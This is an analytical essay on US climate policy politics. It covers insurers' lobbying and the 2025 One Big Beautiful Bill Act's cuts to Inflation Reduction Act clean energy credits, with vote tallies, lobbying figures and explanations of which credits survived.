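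The alliance relaxed its rules in 2023, but Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose* counted only 11 members at the end. UNEP closed it on 25 April 2024 and started the Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero, which does not require members to set targets. UNEP's finance arm, UNEP FI (2024), lists 19 insurers and reinsurers as the forum's founding participants, none from the United States. Only two of the alliance's eight founders, Aviva and Generali, are among them.

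Antitrust law explains the alliance's collapse much better than it explains why insurers lobby so little for climate policy. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. The attorneys general objected to private commitments about whom to insure, so insurers could have left the alliance and still campaigned together for a carbon price or a clean energy subsidy.

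### What insurers asked for in 2025

Insurers did lobby over the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the US tax and spending law of July 2025 that ended or shortened many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy credits. Insurance Business' *Industry groups split on One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies defended the existing tax treatment of insurance losses and opposed a limit on companies' deductions for state and local taxes. Property insurers also wanted a new tax on investors who pay for other people's lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings, whom they blame for rising legal costs. Congress left the proposed tax of nearly 41% out of the final law, according to Insurance Journal's *Tax Increase on Litigation Funders Does Not Make Final Budget Bill* (2025).

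Several insurance associations supported the bill as a whole. The House Majority Whip's *Overall Support*, a list of endorsements, quotes the American Council of Life Insurers calling it a "landmark tax bill". LobbyMap's *American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA)* reports that the association, whose members pay for storm and fire damage, endorsed the House version in May 2025. InfluenceMap, the non-profit that runs the LobbyMap database and campaigns for more transparency about lobbying, rates APCIA's record on climate-related financial policy as generally negative but calls its position on the Inflation Reduction Act's climate provisions unclear. APCIA may have wanted the bill's tax changes without caring either way about the clean energy credits.

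None of these accounts mentions an insurance group defending the credits. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because a company that insures wind farms could have lobbied quietly or through a clean energy association. But it does suggest that the credits were not a priority for the industry's main associations, which were also dealing with taxes and lawsuits. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that APCIA was still promoting bills on lawsuit funding in November 2025.

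When the associations did lobby on climate change, they mostly resisted being regulated themselves. APCIA supported bills in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to stop a federal office from collecting climate data from insurers, and in June 2025 it opposed a New York bill that would have required companies to disclose their emissions. International supervisors consulted the industry in 2023 and 2024 on how to oversee climate risk. Capital & Main's *As Climate Crisis Upended Homeowners Insurance, the Industry Resisted Regulation* reported InfluenceMap's finding that most of the industry groups it examined played down the danger. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations wrote that natural disasters "occur reasonably rarely". A spokesperson for the supervisors said the responses had led to no "material changes" in their final paper.

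Groups that oppose a disclosure rule may still support cuts in emissions. Insurance Europe, one of the groups involved, said that climate change required urgent action and that it had only given its view of what supervisors should do. Still, when an association tells regulators that climate risk is manageable, it becomes harder for environmentalists to cite insurers as evidence of the danger.

### Influence through the terms of cover

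Insurers can affect energy projects without lobbying or legislation, because few banks will lend to a power station or pipeline that nobody insures. Munich Re stopped insuring new coal mines and coal-fired plants in 2018. In April 2023, just after leaving the alliance, it also stopped covering projects to develop new oil and gas fields.

If one insurer turns down a coal plant and ten others are willing to cover it, the developer may pay a little more and build it anyway. A joint refusal would be much more powerful, but the attorneys general showed how risky that is. Phelan and colleagues, writing before the alliance existed, found that very few insurers had refused to cover fossil fuel projects or sold their investments in them.

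APCIA has defended insurers' freedom to make these decisions. In 2023 it opposed bills in Texas, South Dakota, Kansas and North Dakota that would have restricted insurers' use of environmental and social factors. The same year, it opposed a Connecticut bill that would have charged insurers extra for covering fossil fuel companies. Both positions make sense for an industry that wants to choose its own customers and prices.

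Insurance terms can also make clean energy more expensive. In 2019 a hailstorm in Texas caused about $70 million of damage at one solar farm. Insurers then limited how much they would pay for hail damage and raised deductibles, which left developers with more of the risk. Many developers now use mounts that tilt the panels steeply when hail is coming, partly because insurers offer better terms for farms that have them.

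## The 2025 fight in Congress over the Inflation Reduction Act

Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 without a single Republican vote, so its designers knew that a later Republican majority might try to repeal it. They hoped that by then too many companies and towns would depend on the law for repeal to succeed. Republicans took control of the White House and both chambers of Congress in January 2025, and within six months they had ended or shortened many of the law's clean energy credits.

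### How the law was supposed to win over Republicans

Most of the Inflation Reduction Act's climate money came as tax credits, which any company could claim if its project met the conditions. Congress set no limit on the total, and the main credits for clean electricity were due to last into the 2030s. A company planning a battery plant also stood to lose years of subsidies if Congress repealed the credits.

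Companies claimed far more of the act's tax credits than Congress had expected. Ted Fertik of the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, said in Phenomenal World's *Energy and the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that official estimates of the credits' ten-year cost had risen from $270 billion to about $825 billion.

Most of the investment went to places that elect Republicans. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy subsidies?*, counted $421 billion of private clean energy investment announced between August 2022 and September 2024, of which 78% was in Republican districts. By May 2025, according to The New Republic, announced investments had reached $642 billion in Republican districts and $187 billion in Democratic ones. Congress did not design the law to produce this split. Fertik explains that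 wind and solar farms need rural land, and that American manufacturing has moved towards the Southeast, where state laws weaken unions.

The law's supporters hoped that voters in these districts would reward Democrats, or at least that their Republican representatives would want the funding to continue. In the Breakthrough Journal essay *After the Green Vortex*, Nordhaus traces this thinking to the "green spiral" that Nina Kelsey described in 2014. He argues that its early versions treated subsidies as temporary help until clean technology became cheap, and that after 2018 Democrats dropped any idea of when the subsidies should end.

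Nordhaus thinks the 2025 repeal disproved the theory. Leah Stokes, who studied the earlier reversals in Ohio and other states, disagrees. In Political Wire's *Bidenomics was more successful than people think* (2026), she calls every part of the standard account of the law's failure "at best incomplete and at worst simply wrong".

### Predictions that it would survive

Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher at Princeton, wrote in January 2023 that the Inflation Reduction Act was "very much designed for political durability". He bet a scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a bottle of Scotch that Congress would not repeal any of the law's subsidies in 2025. He would lose if Congress repealed even one minor credit. The Cato Institute (2025) reports that he lost and honored the bet.

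The winner of the bet thought the law was fragile because Democrats had passed it through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. A party can therefore pass such a law without any support from its opponents, who can repeal it the same way once they control Congress and the presidency. He agreed that the subsidies had created a vocal constituency, but said it was too weak to defeat the people who wanted to end them.

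In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser, at the University of Oxford, named 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act. Fourteen had signed a letter defending the act's clean energy tax credits. Mihan and Fankhauser chose the other 18 by scoring the remaining House Republicans on how much clean energy investment companies had announced in the district, how competitive the seat was, and how the member had voted on environmental bills.

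Republicans had won only 220 of the 435 House seats, so a few defections could defeat a bill. Mihan and Fankhauser concluded that large-scale repeal would be difficult and that the law would probably survive in amended form. They also warned that party leaders might pressure even some of the letter's signers into voting for repeal. Georgetown Law's *How the Inflation Reduction Act May Take a Similar Path* predicted that full repeal could be "politically calamitous" for Republicans in the 2026 midterms.

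The Oxford data already gave reason to doubt that investment would create allies. The largest projects had mostly gone to safe Republican seats. Of the 25 House Republicans with the most investment in their districts, only four were among the 32. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, whose district had the most at $12.8 billion, was not one of them. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania was on the list because of his competitive seat and strong environmental record, although his district had no recorded investment.

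### Letters and meetings

In the letter that Mihan and Fankhauser used, dated 6 August 2024, Andrew Garbarino of New York and 17 other House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the clean energy credits if their party won the election. The letter was cautious and accepted the repeal of other parts of the law. Three of the signers then lost their seats, and John Curtis of Utah moved to the Senate, which left 14 in the House.

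In March 2025 a group of House Republicans made a similar appeal to Jason Smith, who chaired the committee that writes tax law. The group included David Joyce of Ohio, whose district has a large battery plant at Lordstown. Fertik noted that Joyce held a safe seat and had no particular record of supporting clean energy, and attributed his support directly to the investment. In April four Republican senators, Lisa Murkowski, Thom Tillis, Jerry Moran and Curtis, wrote to their leader to oppose full repeal.

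Twelve House Republicans wrote to Smith again in May. According to pv magazine USA's *House Republicans warn electricity costs will rise under clean energy tax credit repeal*, they asked him to keep the two main clean electricity credits and companies' right to sell their credits for cash. They warned that repeal would raise electricity costs by 10%, but also said it was "not unreasonable" to phase the credits out. So before bargaining had properly begun, the group had told party leaders it would accept cuts.

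SEIA's *Energy Companies and Investors Mobilize Lobbying Blitz on Tax Credits* describes a lobbying campaign by the solar industry's main association and its allies in hydropower, offshore wind and construction. They arranged more than 100 meetings with members of Congress and their staff, and more than 1,850 companies sent letters. They talked about manufacturing, competition with China and the share of investment in Republican districts, and said little about the climate.

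The investment figures did not persuade supporters of repeal. In a May letter, 39 House conservatives objected that subsidies had helped solar power supply 61% of new US generating capacity in 2024, and they called the resulting jobs a market distortion. The American Energy Alliance's *Repeal the IRA in the Reconciliation Bill* (2025) put the cost of the energy subsidies at $936 billion to $1.97 trillion over a decade.

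Opponents had also learned from the past, when Congress had often set an end date for wind and solar credits and then extended them after the politics changed. Tom Pyle, the alliance's president, said one of the highest priorities was to end the credits before President Trump left office. Epstein made the same demand of the Senate in *How the Senate can save hundreds of billions of dollars*. They understood that credits still in place after Trump left would have time to gain new defenders.

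### The money

The American Clean Power Association, the country's largest renewable energy group, spent $3.8 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. Cama and Brugger (2025), in *Lobbyists spent millions to save green energy. Wins were few*, report that this was more than six times what it had spent a year earlier. The group, launched in 2021, had never before spent more than $700,000 in a quarter.

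The Solar Energy Industries Association more than doubled its lobbying spending to $950,000. First Solar, a panel manufacturer, spent $520,000, and T1 Energy, a solar and battery maker that had no lobbyists until November 2024, spent $260,000. Some of this money went towards other issues, but the firms clearly organised once they had something to lose.

Inside Climate News gave totals for the first half of the year that average about $35 million a quarter for oil and gas and $20 million for renewable energy. Figures for the same quarter would allow a closer comparison, but the American Clean Power Association spent roughly a tenth as much in its record quarter as the whole oil and gas industry did in an average one. Oil and gas spent less than twice as much as the renewable energy industry as a whole.

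Not all of the oil and gas industry's political spending went towards attacking the credits, and Exxon received some of the law's subsidies. The loudest demands for repeal came from conservative legislators and advocacy groups, so the industry's total spending is a poor measure of their strength.

Clean energy companies hired Republican lobbyists and focused on moderates whose districts had large investments. The solar association cited research it had commissioned that found repeal threatened 330,000 jobs, and its staff handed out stickers with Trump's slogan "energy dominance". Pyle told Cama and Brugger that the wind and solar lobbies had built their relationships with Democrats and green groups, and then ran into "a brick wall in the name of President Donald Trump". Jeff Navin, whose firm lobbies for solar manufacturers and battery companies, said that some solar manufacturers and nuclear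 and biofuel companies did better after sending their chief executives to the Capitol.

### The House votes for the package

Republican leaders put the energy cuts into a single bill with tax cuts, border security, defence spending and cuts to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They could lose only three votes in the House, which gave any small group of Republicans a chance to demand changes.

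Two groups openly threatened to defeat the bill. Five Republicans from New York, New Jersey and California wanted a larger federal deduction for state and local taxes. Fiscal hardliners, unofficially led by Chip Roy of Texas, wanted deeper cuts to Medicaid and a faster end to the energy credits.

Leaders gave both groups much of what they wanted. They raised the cap on the tax deduction and, to satisfy the hardliners, made the energy provisions harsher than in the committee's version. To get a credit, new wind and solar farms would have to start construction within 60 days of the law's signing and be running by the end of 2028.

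The members who had written letters about the energy credits outnumbered the five who wanted the tax deduction, but they made no such threat. Some belonged to both groups. Garbarino had led the August letter, but according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025), he was pressing for the higher deduction before the vote. Fertik said that these members had to choose between the deduction and the energy credits, and chose the deduction.

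Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* gives the results of the three votes on passage.

| Vote | Result | Republicans who did not vote yes | The 32 on the Oxford list |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, 22 May | 215–214, with one "present" | Massie and Davidson voted no; Harris voted present; Garbarino and Schweikert missed the vote | 31 yes, one absent |
| Senate, 1 July | 51–50, with the vice-president breaking the tie | Collins, Paul and Tillis voted no | Not applicable |
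| House, 3 July | 218–214 | Fitzpatrick and Massie voted no | 31 yes, one no |

Thirteen of the 14 remaining signers of the August letter voted for the package in May, though Nordhaus wrote afterward that all 14 had. Garbarino missed the vote. Speaker Johnson said that Garbarino had fallen asleep in the back. In a statement quoted by McNally (2025), in *House speaker says LI Rep. Garbarino fell asleep during vote*, Garbarino said that he was "moments away from the House floor, to vote 'yes'" when the vote closed. All 14 voted for the final bill in July, so the error does not affect Nordhaus's argument.

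The signers could reply that they had opposed only full repeal, and that the final law kept some credits. This defence is stronger for the July vote than for the May vote, because Fertik described the energy cuts that reached the House floor in May as probably equivalent to full repeal. The signers also voted for those cuts, except for Garbarino, who had intended to.

Fitzpatrick was the only one of the 32 who voted no on the final bill. He had supported the House version in May and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), changed his mind because of the Senate's amendments to Medicaid. Massie and Davidson had voted no in May because they thought the bill increased the deficit. None of the three gave the loss of the clean energy credits as the reason.

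There were enough letter writers to defeat the bill in the House. If one Republican had switched from yes to no in May, it would have failed. In July, two switches would have produced a tie, which defeats a bill in the House.

### The Senate's bargain over construction deadlines

Soon after the House passed the bill in May, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to repair its energy provisions. They wanted companies to remain able to sell their tax credits, simpler restrictions on Chinese suppliers and more gradual phase-outs. The Senate Finance Committee's June draft gave them part of this. It treated nuclear, geothermal and battery projects much more generously than the House bill had, but ended the credits for wind and solar quickly.

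Late in June, Senate leaders proposed worse terms for wind and solar developers. New projects would have had to start generating power by the end of 2027 to get the credit. Another provision would have taxed wind and solar projects that used too much equipment from China and certain other countries.

The type of deadline matters because large projects take years. Suppose a company starts building a wind farm in spring 2026 and needs two and a half years to finish it. If the law requires the turbines to be running by the end of 2027, the company gets no credit, and a bank that expects this will not lend. If the law requires only that construction start by a certain date, a company that meets that date can claim the credit when the wind farm opens in 2028.

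Republican senators Curtis of Utah, Joni Ernst of Iowa and Chuck Grassley of Iowa pressed for a deadline based on the start of construction. Iowa gets more than half of its electricity from wind, and Grassley had helped create the wind credit in 1992. In the final bill, projects that began construction within a year of the law's signing were exempt from the 2027 deadline. Leaders also dropped the proposed tax.

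This is the best evidence from 2025 that an established green industry can change a decision. Senate leaders could lose only three Republican votes, and two of the three senators who received the concession were from a state with a large, old wind industry. But outsiders cannot know whether any of them would have voted no without it, and all three supported the final bill. Of the four senators who had written in April, only Tillis voted against the bill, and his main objection was to the Medicaid cuts.

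Lobbyists disagreed about whether the result was a defeat. Colin Hayes, who represents clean energy and battery clients, said that "anything north of complete repeal was a win", because every Republican had voted against the original law. Jason Grumet, who runs the American Clean Power Association, admitted that he and others had underestimated how badly Republicans wanted to undo anything connected with Biden.

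### Why so few Republicans resisted

Party loyalty mattered. Trump had campaigned against what he called the "Green New Scam" and disliked wind power in particular. A Republican who voted no would have defied him on his main bill and risked a primary challenge. The New Republic argues that these members could have lost their seats for saving Biden's best-known law, and that letting investment leave their districts was less risky.

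House Republicans had also voted to cut the credits in 2023, when Trump was out of office. Trellis' *The House votes to reverse the IRA's tax incentives* reports that only four of them opposed that bill, which had no chance of becoming law under Biden. Leaders had dropped cuts to several biofuel credits from the bill at the last minute because Republicans from Iowa and other farm states objected. So party loyalty did not stop Republicans from defending parts of the law when they cared enough about them.

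The credits were an attractive target because Republicans needed revenue. Extending the expiring 2017 tax cuts would cost about $350 billion a year, and Republicans wanted roughly $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years to cover their new tax cuts and spending. The House version saved about $560 billion by cutting the energy credits, more than from anything except Medicaid. Repeal would have saved less than half as much if companies had claimed only the $270 billion that Congress first expected. As in Spain, the growth that was supposed to protect the policy also raised its cost, which gave politicians a reason to cut it.

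Clean energy also had to compete with popular programmes for the same money. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked why Congress would "defund rural hospitals in order to pay for Chinese solar panels". The search for money alone does not explain the cuts Republicans chose, because the House bill expanded credits for ethanol and renewable diesel while taking them away from wind and solar.

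Because everything was in one package, members never had to decide on the energy credits separately. Voting no also meant voting against extending the 2017 tax cuts, and without an extension income taxes would rise the next year. A member could want to keep a battery credit and still think it was worth less than the rest of the bill. Members could still bargain over the package's contents, as supporters of the state and local tax deduction did.

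Others blame how new the industry was. Factories take years to build, and The New Republic cites a Financial Times report that companies had delayed or paused 40% of the major manufacturing investments announced in the law's first year. A town whose factory hasn't opened yet has fewer workers and suppliers to object. But wind and solar developers had received federal tax credits for decades and fared worse than many of the new manufacturers, so age alone cannot explain who lost.

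The fifth explanation, which Fertik favours, is that nobody gave Republican leaders a reason to fear losing the vote. The leaders made concessions to members who threatened to defeat the bill and could safely disappoint those who wrote polite letters. The industry gave legislators little reason to take a risk for it. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, praised the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, gave nearly 59% of its 2024 federal campaign donations to Republicans, and then applauded the law that cut the credits.

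The clean energy Republicans' lack of a credible threat best explains the outcome in the House, because leaders facing the same tiny majority treated the other two groups so differently. They probably made no threat mainly because of party loyalty and the consequences of defeating the whole package.

All five explanations predict the same yes votes, so the roll calls can't show which is right. A separate vote on restoring the wind and solar credits would be much better evidence. If most of the 31 supported it, the package would look like the main obstacle in 2025. If they supported it only when the bill included a way to pay for it, revenue would look more important. If they refused even then, party loyalty would be the more likely reason, particularly if they changed their minds under a Republican president who did not mind wind power.

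The industry's youth would be a more convincing explanation if a later repeal attempt met stronger resistance in the same districts after more factories had opened. Party leaders' private vote counts would show whether any members had threatened to vote no and what the leaders offered them in response.

Researchers could also compare Republicans in similar seats who had different amounts of investment. In a rough first comparison using the Oxford data, two of the 25 House Republicans with the most clean energy investment in their districts (8%) had signed the August 2024 letter, compared with 12 of the other 195 (about 6%). With so few signers, that difference could easily be chance, and most of the signers held competitive seats or represented states with high local taxes.

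## Which tax credits survived, and why

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act ended the tax credits for electric cars and home solar panels within months of its signing on 4 July 2025. It also extended the credit for clean fuels and raised one for carbon capture. The same Republicans voted for all of this in one package, so party loyalty and a narrow majority alone cannot explain why some beneficiaries did much better than others.

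The table relies mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), a two-part briefing for legislators, and on a summary by EESI, an environmental non-profit. The last column gives estimates by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), which calculates what tax bills cost. The periods these estimates cover range from eight to ten years.

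| Credit | Who benefits | Under the Inflation Reduction Act | Under the 2025 law | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wind and solar power** | Developers, investors, utilities, landowners who collect rent | Credits for new plants until at least 2032 | Ends unless construction starts by 4 July 2026 or the plant is running by the end of 2027 | Saves $152 billion, counting all changes to the clean electricity credits |
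| **Storage** | Battery developers, utilities | An investment credit on similar terms | Continues in full for projects started by 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement | Included above |
| **Geothermal** | Drilling and power companies | As for wind and solar | As for storage | Included above |
| **Nuclear** | Utilities, reactor developers | One credit for existing plants, and the clean electricity credits for new ones | Both continue, with foreign restrictions | None for existing plants |
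| **Carbon capture** | Oil producers, factories, power plants | $85 a tonne for permanent storage, less for use in oil fields | $85 a tonne for either | Costs $11 billion |
| **Hydrogen** | Gas companies, renewable hydrogen start-ups | Up to about $3 a kilogram if construction starts before 2033 | Construction must start before 2028 | Saves $6 billion |
| **Clean fuels** | Farmers, biofuel producers | Up to $1 a gallon, or $1.75 for aviation fuel, through 2027 | Continues through 2029 with looser emissions rules; aviation fuel drops to $1 | Costs $26 billion |
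| **Component manufacturing** | Makers of batteries, solar panels and wind parts; mineral processors | A payment for what a factory produces | Ends for wind parts after 2027 and shrinks for minerals from 2031; adds coal for steelmaking | Saves $49 billion |
| **Electric cars** | Buyers, leasing companies, carmakers | Up to $7,500 for a new car | Ends after 30 September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
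| **Home solar** | Homeowners, installers | 30% of the cost, through 2034 | Ends after 2025 | Saves $77 billion |

Congress did not change the tax credits for wind and solar projects that began construction before 2025. These projects can still claim the credits that existed before the Inflation Reduction Act, in the more generous form the act gave them.

### Why the cost estimates disagree

In May 2023 the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimated that abolishing the clean electricity investment credit would save $90.5 billion from 2026 to 2033. In July 2025 it estimated that restricting the same credit would save $136.7 billion over the same years. Restricting a credit cannot save more than abolishing it, so the two estimates are not comparable. The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference to changes in JCT's methods, data or assumptions.

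The cost of the credits is hard to estimate, mainly because Congress set no limit on them, so any estimate depends on how many projects analysts expect. Early estimates of the ten-year cost ranged from $391 billion to $1.2 trillion, according to *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026).

Official estimates for a single credit can also differ. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a budget watchdog, compared the Treasury's figures with JCT's estimates for the House version of the bill. The Treasury estimated that the hydrogen credit would cost $57.9 billion, but JCT expected closing it to new projects after 2025 to save only $9.2 billion. The Treasury estimated that the home solar credit would cost $50 billion, while JCT expected ending it to save $77.4 billion. Cost and savings are different quantities, but that can hardly explain why the savings estimate for home solar is higher than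 the cost estimate.

These numbers are therefore safer for ranking the cuts than for adding them up. Muresianu, in *How the One Big Beautiful Bill Changes Green Energy Tax Credits*, estimates that the law saves $484.5 billion over ten years after subtracting the expansions, out of a total cost of about $1 trillion. On those figures, Congress took away roughly half the money. Bermel (2026), in *Glass Half Full*, a commentary published by an MIT research centre, stresses that most of the credits remain in place. Both can be right because the credits Congress ended were some of the most expensive.

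### Fossil fuel and farm interests

Carbon capture is the best evidence that a credit survives when its beneficiaries overlap with older, Republican-leaning industries. Oil companies pump carbon dioxide into ageing fields to push out more oil. The Inflation Reduction Act set a lower credit for this use than for permanent storage, and the 2025 law raised it by about 40% to make the two equal.

Congress also stopped regulators from counting the emissions caused when biofuel crops displace other farming onto newly cleared land. This makes fuel from American crops look cleaner and increases its credit. Geothermal companies also have ties to the oil industry, since they use similar drilling rigs and crews.

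Even the cut to the hydrogen credit partly fits this pattern. As of May 2024, most American hydrogen projects whose owners had decided to invest relied on the carbon capture credit, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Companies that make hydrogen from natural gas and capture the carbon therefore lost little, while those that use renewable electricity lost five years of the hydrogen credit.

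Storage, nuclear power and wind fit the pattern badly. Storage competes with gas plants during the hours of highest demand, and nuclear power competes with them all day, yet both kept their credits. Farmers collect rent from wind turbines, and Iowa's senators fought for the wind industry, but new wind farms got only a year's grace and the makers of wind parts lost their credit early.

### Industries that can switch

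Nils Kupzok, who developed the theory of the decarbonizable sector with Jonas Nahm, defended the Inflation Reduction Act's strategy in *Foreign Affairs* after the repeal. Kupzok (2025) writes in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions* that the act brought together environmentalists, green industries and industries that "could be green" within a decade or two. According to an automated digest, AllMind AI's *Climate Policy Is Still Good for Business*, he argues that industrial lobbying preserved support for manufacturing, geothermal power, advanced nuclear reactors and batteries.

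Utilities own nuclear plants and batteries, and carmakers kept most of the credit for making batteries. But carmakers are the standard example of a decarbonizable industry, yet the electric car credits were the largest cut in the table. The Center on Global Energy Policy reports that about half of the electric cars sold in the United States had received the $7,500 credit. One forecaster expected electric car sales to fall by more than 40% through 2030.

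The same 2025 law also abolished the fines for carmakers that miss fuel economy standards. Kupzok and Nahm had found that carmakers asked for subsidies when they expected penalties, so losing the subsidy and the penalty together may be why they did not fight harder. That explanation would reconcile their response with the theory, but it would also mean that carmakers support climate policy only while they face the threat of penalties.

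Wind and solar power fit no better, because utilities build wind and solar farms too. The decarbonizable sector alone cannot explain the success of geothermal companies, which have no polluting business to convert. Kupzok's wider coalition includes industries that are already green, but these include wind and solar developers, who lost.

### Visibility and party

The AllMind AI digest also suggests that Congress cut the credits that were visible to the public and kept the ones that weren't. The credits for electric cars and home solar fit this well. The credit for a new electric car was visible to the 487,990 people who claimed it in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's count.

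The wind and solar credits don't fit well with the explanation that credits survived when the public didn't notice them. Everyone can see a turbine, but few people know what tax credit its owner claims. Hydrogen producers lost years of eligibility although hardly anybody had heard of their credit. The largest cut among the car credits, at $104.5 billion, was to a credit for businesses, although many drivers benefited from it through cheaper leases.

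The two rows that do fit also have a simpler explanation. A person who buys an electric car claims the credit once and then has no reason to defend it. Such buyers are one of Olson's latent groups, too numerous and too lightly affected to organise. Congress may have cut their credits because nobody was lobbying for them. Visibility and weak organisation would each explain the same two rows, so the table cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

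Party identity better explains which credits survived. By 2025 many Republicans associated wind, solar power and electric cars with Democratic climate policy, while nuclear power, geothermal energy, carbon capture and biofuels had support in both parties. Storage fits this explanation worst, because it kept its credit even though developers often build batteries alongside solar farms and many of the batteries come from China. Solar panel factories also kept their credit, although solar farms lost theirs. Hydrogen was not identified with either party, but Congress still shortened its credit by five years.

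The party a technology is associated with can also change. Bermel notes that Congress had always extended the wind and solar credits with votes from both parties, and she thinks the Inflation Reduction Act turned many leading Republicans against clean energy. If she is right, the act weakened the credits by making them a Democratic achievement, a form of self-undermining feedback that its designers did not plan for.

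Local interests have sometimes outweighed party loyalty on narrower questions. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* points to a series of stand-alone votes on solar tariffs in 2023.

### Two other explanations and a judgement

Cost is a plausible alternative to all four explanations. Noah Kaufman, writing for the Center on Global Energy Policy, notes that Congress mostly kept support for technologies that supply little energy so far. Subsidising them costs little, and legislators who don't care about the climate can still justify it as support for innovation. The three biggest savings in the table came from cutting credits for electric cars, wind and solar farms, and home solar. But Congress also cut the hydrogen credit, which saved only $6 billion, and kept the credit for existing nuclear plants, although JCT estimated in 2023 that repealing it would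 save $24.9 billion.

Another possibility is that Republicans wanted power plants that can run in any weather. Muresianu describes the new rule as support for zero-emission sources of steady power. This explanation fits every electricity credit in the table, if batteries count as steady power, but it cannot explain what happened to the credits for cars, homes or hydrogen.

Ten rows are too few to decide firmly among six explanations. Party identity and cost seem to explain most of the cuts. Fossil fuel and farm interests better explain the expansions, since the two credits that Congress made more generous overall go largely to oil or farm businesses.

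The size of a green industry explains very little about which credits survived. Wind and solar developers lost their credits even though they had the most projects, the most workers and the biggest trade groups, while geothermal companies kept theirs despite having built almost nothing with them. This counts against the idea that a policy becomes safer just by creating more beneficiaries. It is weaker evidence against the influence of lobbying in general, because a small industry that asks for little money may be easy to satisfy.

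Keeping a credit did not always save the businesses that relied on it. A credit for making batteries, for example, is worth less when fewer people buy electric cars. The manufacturing credit had prompted $186 billion of private investment, mostly in electric cars and batteries, according to C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025). Bermel reports that investment in clean energy factories then fell for six quarters in a row, to $8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The law cannot be the whole cause, because the fall began in late 2024, before the law existed.

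### Safe harbour and the July 2026 deadline

Safe harbour rules let a project keep a tax credit if work on it began before the deadline. A developer can qualify by starting work on the site or having a major piece of equipment built, and then has about four years to finish.

Suppose a solar farm costs $150 million and qualifies for a 30% credit, worth $45 million. If the developer began work in June 2026, it can finish in 2030 and still receive the credit. A competitor that began in August 2026 has to have its farm running by the end of 2027 to receive it, which is hardly possible for many large projects.

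Days after signing the law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten the test for starting construction. The accounting firm EY (2025) thought the new threshold would probably be significantly higher. The guidance that followed in August stopped large projects from qualifying just by spending 5% of their cost, but they could still qualify by doing physical work.

Developers rushed to secure the credits before the cutoff. By June 2026, more than 200 gigawatts of solar projects had effectively done so, according to a count by the research firm Wood Mackenzie reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush*. That is nearly enough to double the country's solar capacity, though many of the projects still had no buyer for their power. LevelTen Energy, which connects buyers and sellers of renewable power, estimated that ending the credits could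 raise contract prices for wind and solar power by 40% to 50%.

These rules may have weakened the industry's opposition to the repeal by protecting its largest firms. This is an inference from the firms' incentives, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Suppose a solar farm with the credit breaks even at $40 a megawatt-hour and an identical farm without it breaks even at $58. The developer with the credit can sell at $55, undercut its rival and make a profit of $15 a megawatt-hour, or $3 million a year on a farm that produces 200,000 megawatt-hours annually. If Congress restored the credit for everyone, new competitors could also sell at $40, and that profit would disappear.

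An established developer with years of protected projects would therefore gain nothing from an extension until it finished those projects, and might even lose from it. Newcomers, small developers and companies that could not start enough projects in time need an extension soonest. Revel Energy, a Californian solar developer, typically builds 15 projects a year and had secured credits for about 10. Firms in this position have less money for lobbying than established developers do.

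Some developers have said they do not want the credits back. The chief executive of Cypress Creek Renewables told a 2026 conference that an extension "would not be good for the industry". Bermel gives such statements weight because they go against the speakers' commercial interest. But a company with a large stock of protected projects may be speaking in its commercial interest. Bermel mentions other possible motives, such as frustration with the new paperwork and a wish to sound confident in a hostile political climate. Telling these motives apart would require knowing how many protected projects each company holds.

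The effect is probably limited and temporary. Many of the protected projects still need buyers, so their developers will compete and give up some of the $15. Panel makers need orders after 2030, whoever places them, so they still have reason to want an extension. The big developers will run short of protected projects around 2029 or 2030, and because large projects take years to plan, they may start wanting one well before then.

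### Record construction and a warning

McCarthy and Krawczyk (2026) write in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' law was supposed to kill clean energy. It didn't* that solar, wind and battery projects made up more than 90% of the power plants that opened in the United States in 2025. The government's energy statisticians expect that share to reach 93% in 2026. The American Clean Power Association reported that the first half of 2026 set a record for new capacity.

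The association's head, Jason Grumet, nevertheless warned of a "cliff" caused by permit problems that could become visible in 2028 or 2029 (Harder, 2026, *Renewables boom faces a Trump-era cliff*). His group counts at least 17 federal actions against wind and solar development since the law passed, including delays to Pentagon reviews of onshore wind farms. Courts have blocked several of the actions. At the end of September 2026, senators were close to a bipartisan deal on permits, but no final vote was expected before the midterm elections.

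The loss of the credits should reduce solar construction later. The research group Energy Innovation expects the backlog to sustain construction until the end of the decade and forecasts that fewer new large solar farms will be built in the early 2030s.

Forecasts of the total loss vary widely. Using Energy Innovation's model, Bermel finds that the United States keeps 74% of the new clean capacity it would have built under the old law and the Biden administration's power plant rules. That figure is an average for 2025 to 2035, and it counts everything built since 2021, much of it finished before the law changed. The share is lower in the final year. By her totals, clean capacity grows to 2.4 times its 2021 level by 2035, compared with 3.3 times under the old policies, so only about 61% of the growth remains.

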